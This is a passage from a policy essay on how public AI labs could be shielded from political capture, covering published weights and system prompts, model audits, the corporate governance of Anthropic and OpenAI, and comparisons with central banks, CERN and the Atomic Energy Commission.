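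### What openness can reveal

A lab can publish a specification whose versions outsiders can compare, along with its training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders can search the data for state propaganda or check whether one source has suddenly become more common. If a model starts praising the government's budget, they can test the checkpoints to find when this began. Outsiders can do much of this with Apertus.

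Published weights still don't show how an agency uses the model. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, gave a model the same 50 short dilemmas about city streets and changed only the instructions. The model chose a compromise in 24% of cases with a prompt by a single author, and in about half with prompts drawn from a collection by community groups. This was a small pilot on a single model, but it gives a good reason to publish system prompts too. Mushkani proposes a public repository that records who wrote each prompt and every later change, and lets affected groups block a prompt until someone has reviewed it.

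Auditors also need to know that they are testing the right model. Tan and colleagues point out that auditors often can't confirm whether the version a company gives them is the one the public uses, and that the company can withdraw their access. A lab could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved model, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single weight. An inspector with access to the lab's computers could then check whether the model running on them matches the code. Tan and colleagues suggest that governments make audit access and saved model versions a condition of public funding, and keep whoever provides the computers separate from the lab under evaluation.

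Openness doesn't stop a government that is willing to apply pressure publicly. The White House published its order against NPR and PBS, and the publicity didn't save the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Openness works by giving critics evidence, so it depends on courts, legislators or voters who are willing to act on that evidence.

Publishing weights also becomes more dangerous as models improve. Anyone who downloads a frontier model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it to attack computer networks, and the lab cannot recall the copies. A lab at the frontier would probably have to keep its weights secret and show its checkpoints only to approved inspectors, and the government might choose those inspectors. The lab could still publish its specification, its system prompts and the reasons for every change.

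### The companies' own safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, but the public can't enforce the directors' duty to consider the public's interests. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Shareholders can also vote to end the company's public benefit status. No court seems to have ordered such a company to put its public purpose ahead of profit.

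Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's directors, is a stronger safeguard because its trustees own no shares. It works like an arm's-length appointments committee. But Anthropic has acknowledged that a large enough majority of shareholders can rewrite the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The trust is also not publicly known to have overruled the company's managers. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand at great risk to its revenue, but nothing suggests that the trustees had to insist on the refusal.

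OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within five days. Charity law later proved more useful in protecting the non-profit's control. In December 2024 the company proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer be in control. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court to protect a charity's assets and purpose.

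In both states, the attorneys general who enforce OpenAI's mission are elected politicians, so they could also use their powers to influence its model. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He relied on consumer protection law, which applies to a company whatever its structure. The companies' safeguards were designed to restrain investors and give little protection against a government.

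### Accountability

The main objection to all these rules is that they protect officials from voters as well as from politicians. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court argued that when a president controls the government, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". It added that agencies outside the president's control are still subject to politics, since they often become more dependent on Congress. The CPB's history supports the second point. The CPB could argue in court that the president had no power over its directors, but it could not stop Congress from taking its money.

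A public lab free of both would leave its model's values to staff whom voters couldn't remove. If the model treated a large part of the population unfairly, those people would reasonably want their representatives to do something about it.

One partial protection is to let elected politicians overrule a public body only if they do so publicly. The British government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England decides which interest rates will meet it. The Treasury can overrule the Bank in extreme circumstances, but it must put the order before Parliament. It has never used this power since the law passed in 1998. Under Australia's reform of research grants, ministers who block a grant on security grounds must also notify Parliament.

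A legislature could design an AI lab in the same way. A statute would state the lab's purpose, an independent board would write the specification, and ministers could overrule the board only through a published order that expired unless the legislature approved it. Private instructions would be illegal. This would stop an adviser from calling the director to press for a change to the system prompt, while still allowing the government to overrule the board openly.

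The comparison with central banks is weakest in judging the lab's performance. Anyone can check whether inflation is near 2%, but people who disagree about politics will also disagree about whether a model is fair. An independent board with such a vague target is harder to hold to account than a central bank. This is a reason to limit the board's independence to subjects where ministers have an obvious interest in the model's answers, such as elections and the government's own record. Elected politicians can still decide matters such as which languages the model should speak and how old its users must be.

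### Whether the examples fit frontier AI

Tan and colleagues call the worry about capture "a valid concern" but argue that the ERC, CERN and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) show that public AI "can be designed to resist capture and reward quality". The ERC's refusal to follow its own president is good evidence, and CERN's record is respectable. The W3C, which sets technical standards for websites, is an odd choice because its members include the largest technology companies. In 2017 it approved a standard for copy protection in web browsers that film and streaming companies wanted, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned in protest.

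None of the three costs nearly as much as a frontier lab. CERN's members pay it somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year. At that rate, the $750 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing would fund CERN for about five centuries. Finance ministers who supplied even a tenth of that would expect more say than CERN's members have. The ERC spends more each year than CERN, but it divides the money among thousands of scientists, so no single decision matters much to a government.

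Military importance is a bigger difference. CERN's convention bars it from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Its members were able to give up control partly because they had agreed to keep out anything an army would want. The Pentagon already treats frontier AI as a military technology, and a government is unlikely to let 24 others vote on a system its own forces depend on.

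Tan and colleagues also mention the Global Positioning System (GPS), the internet and the Hubble telescope as successes of public institutions. These are good evidence that governments can build advanced technology, but GPS is a poor example of insulation from political pressure, because the US military runs it and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000.

The early history of nuclear research is a closer comparison. In 1946 Congress transferred control of nuclear technology from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members had fixed terms. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the commission's scientific advisers and opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, after he was questioned at length about that advice, the commission voted 4–1 to withdraw his security clearance, partly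 because of his past links with communists. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the US government annulled the decision because the process had been unfair. Civilian control and fixed terms had not protected a scientist who gave unwelcome advice about a weapon the government wanted.

Tan and colleagues' claim is reasonable for labs like the one behind Apertus, which cost little by frontier standards and have no military role. Their examples don't prove it for a frontier lab. A government could make the claim more plausible by keeping all military work out of the public lab, as CERN's founders did, and buying its military models elsewhere. The lab would lose a source of funding and powerful supporters, but generals would have less reason to care what its model refuses to do.
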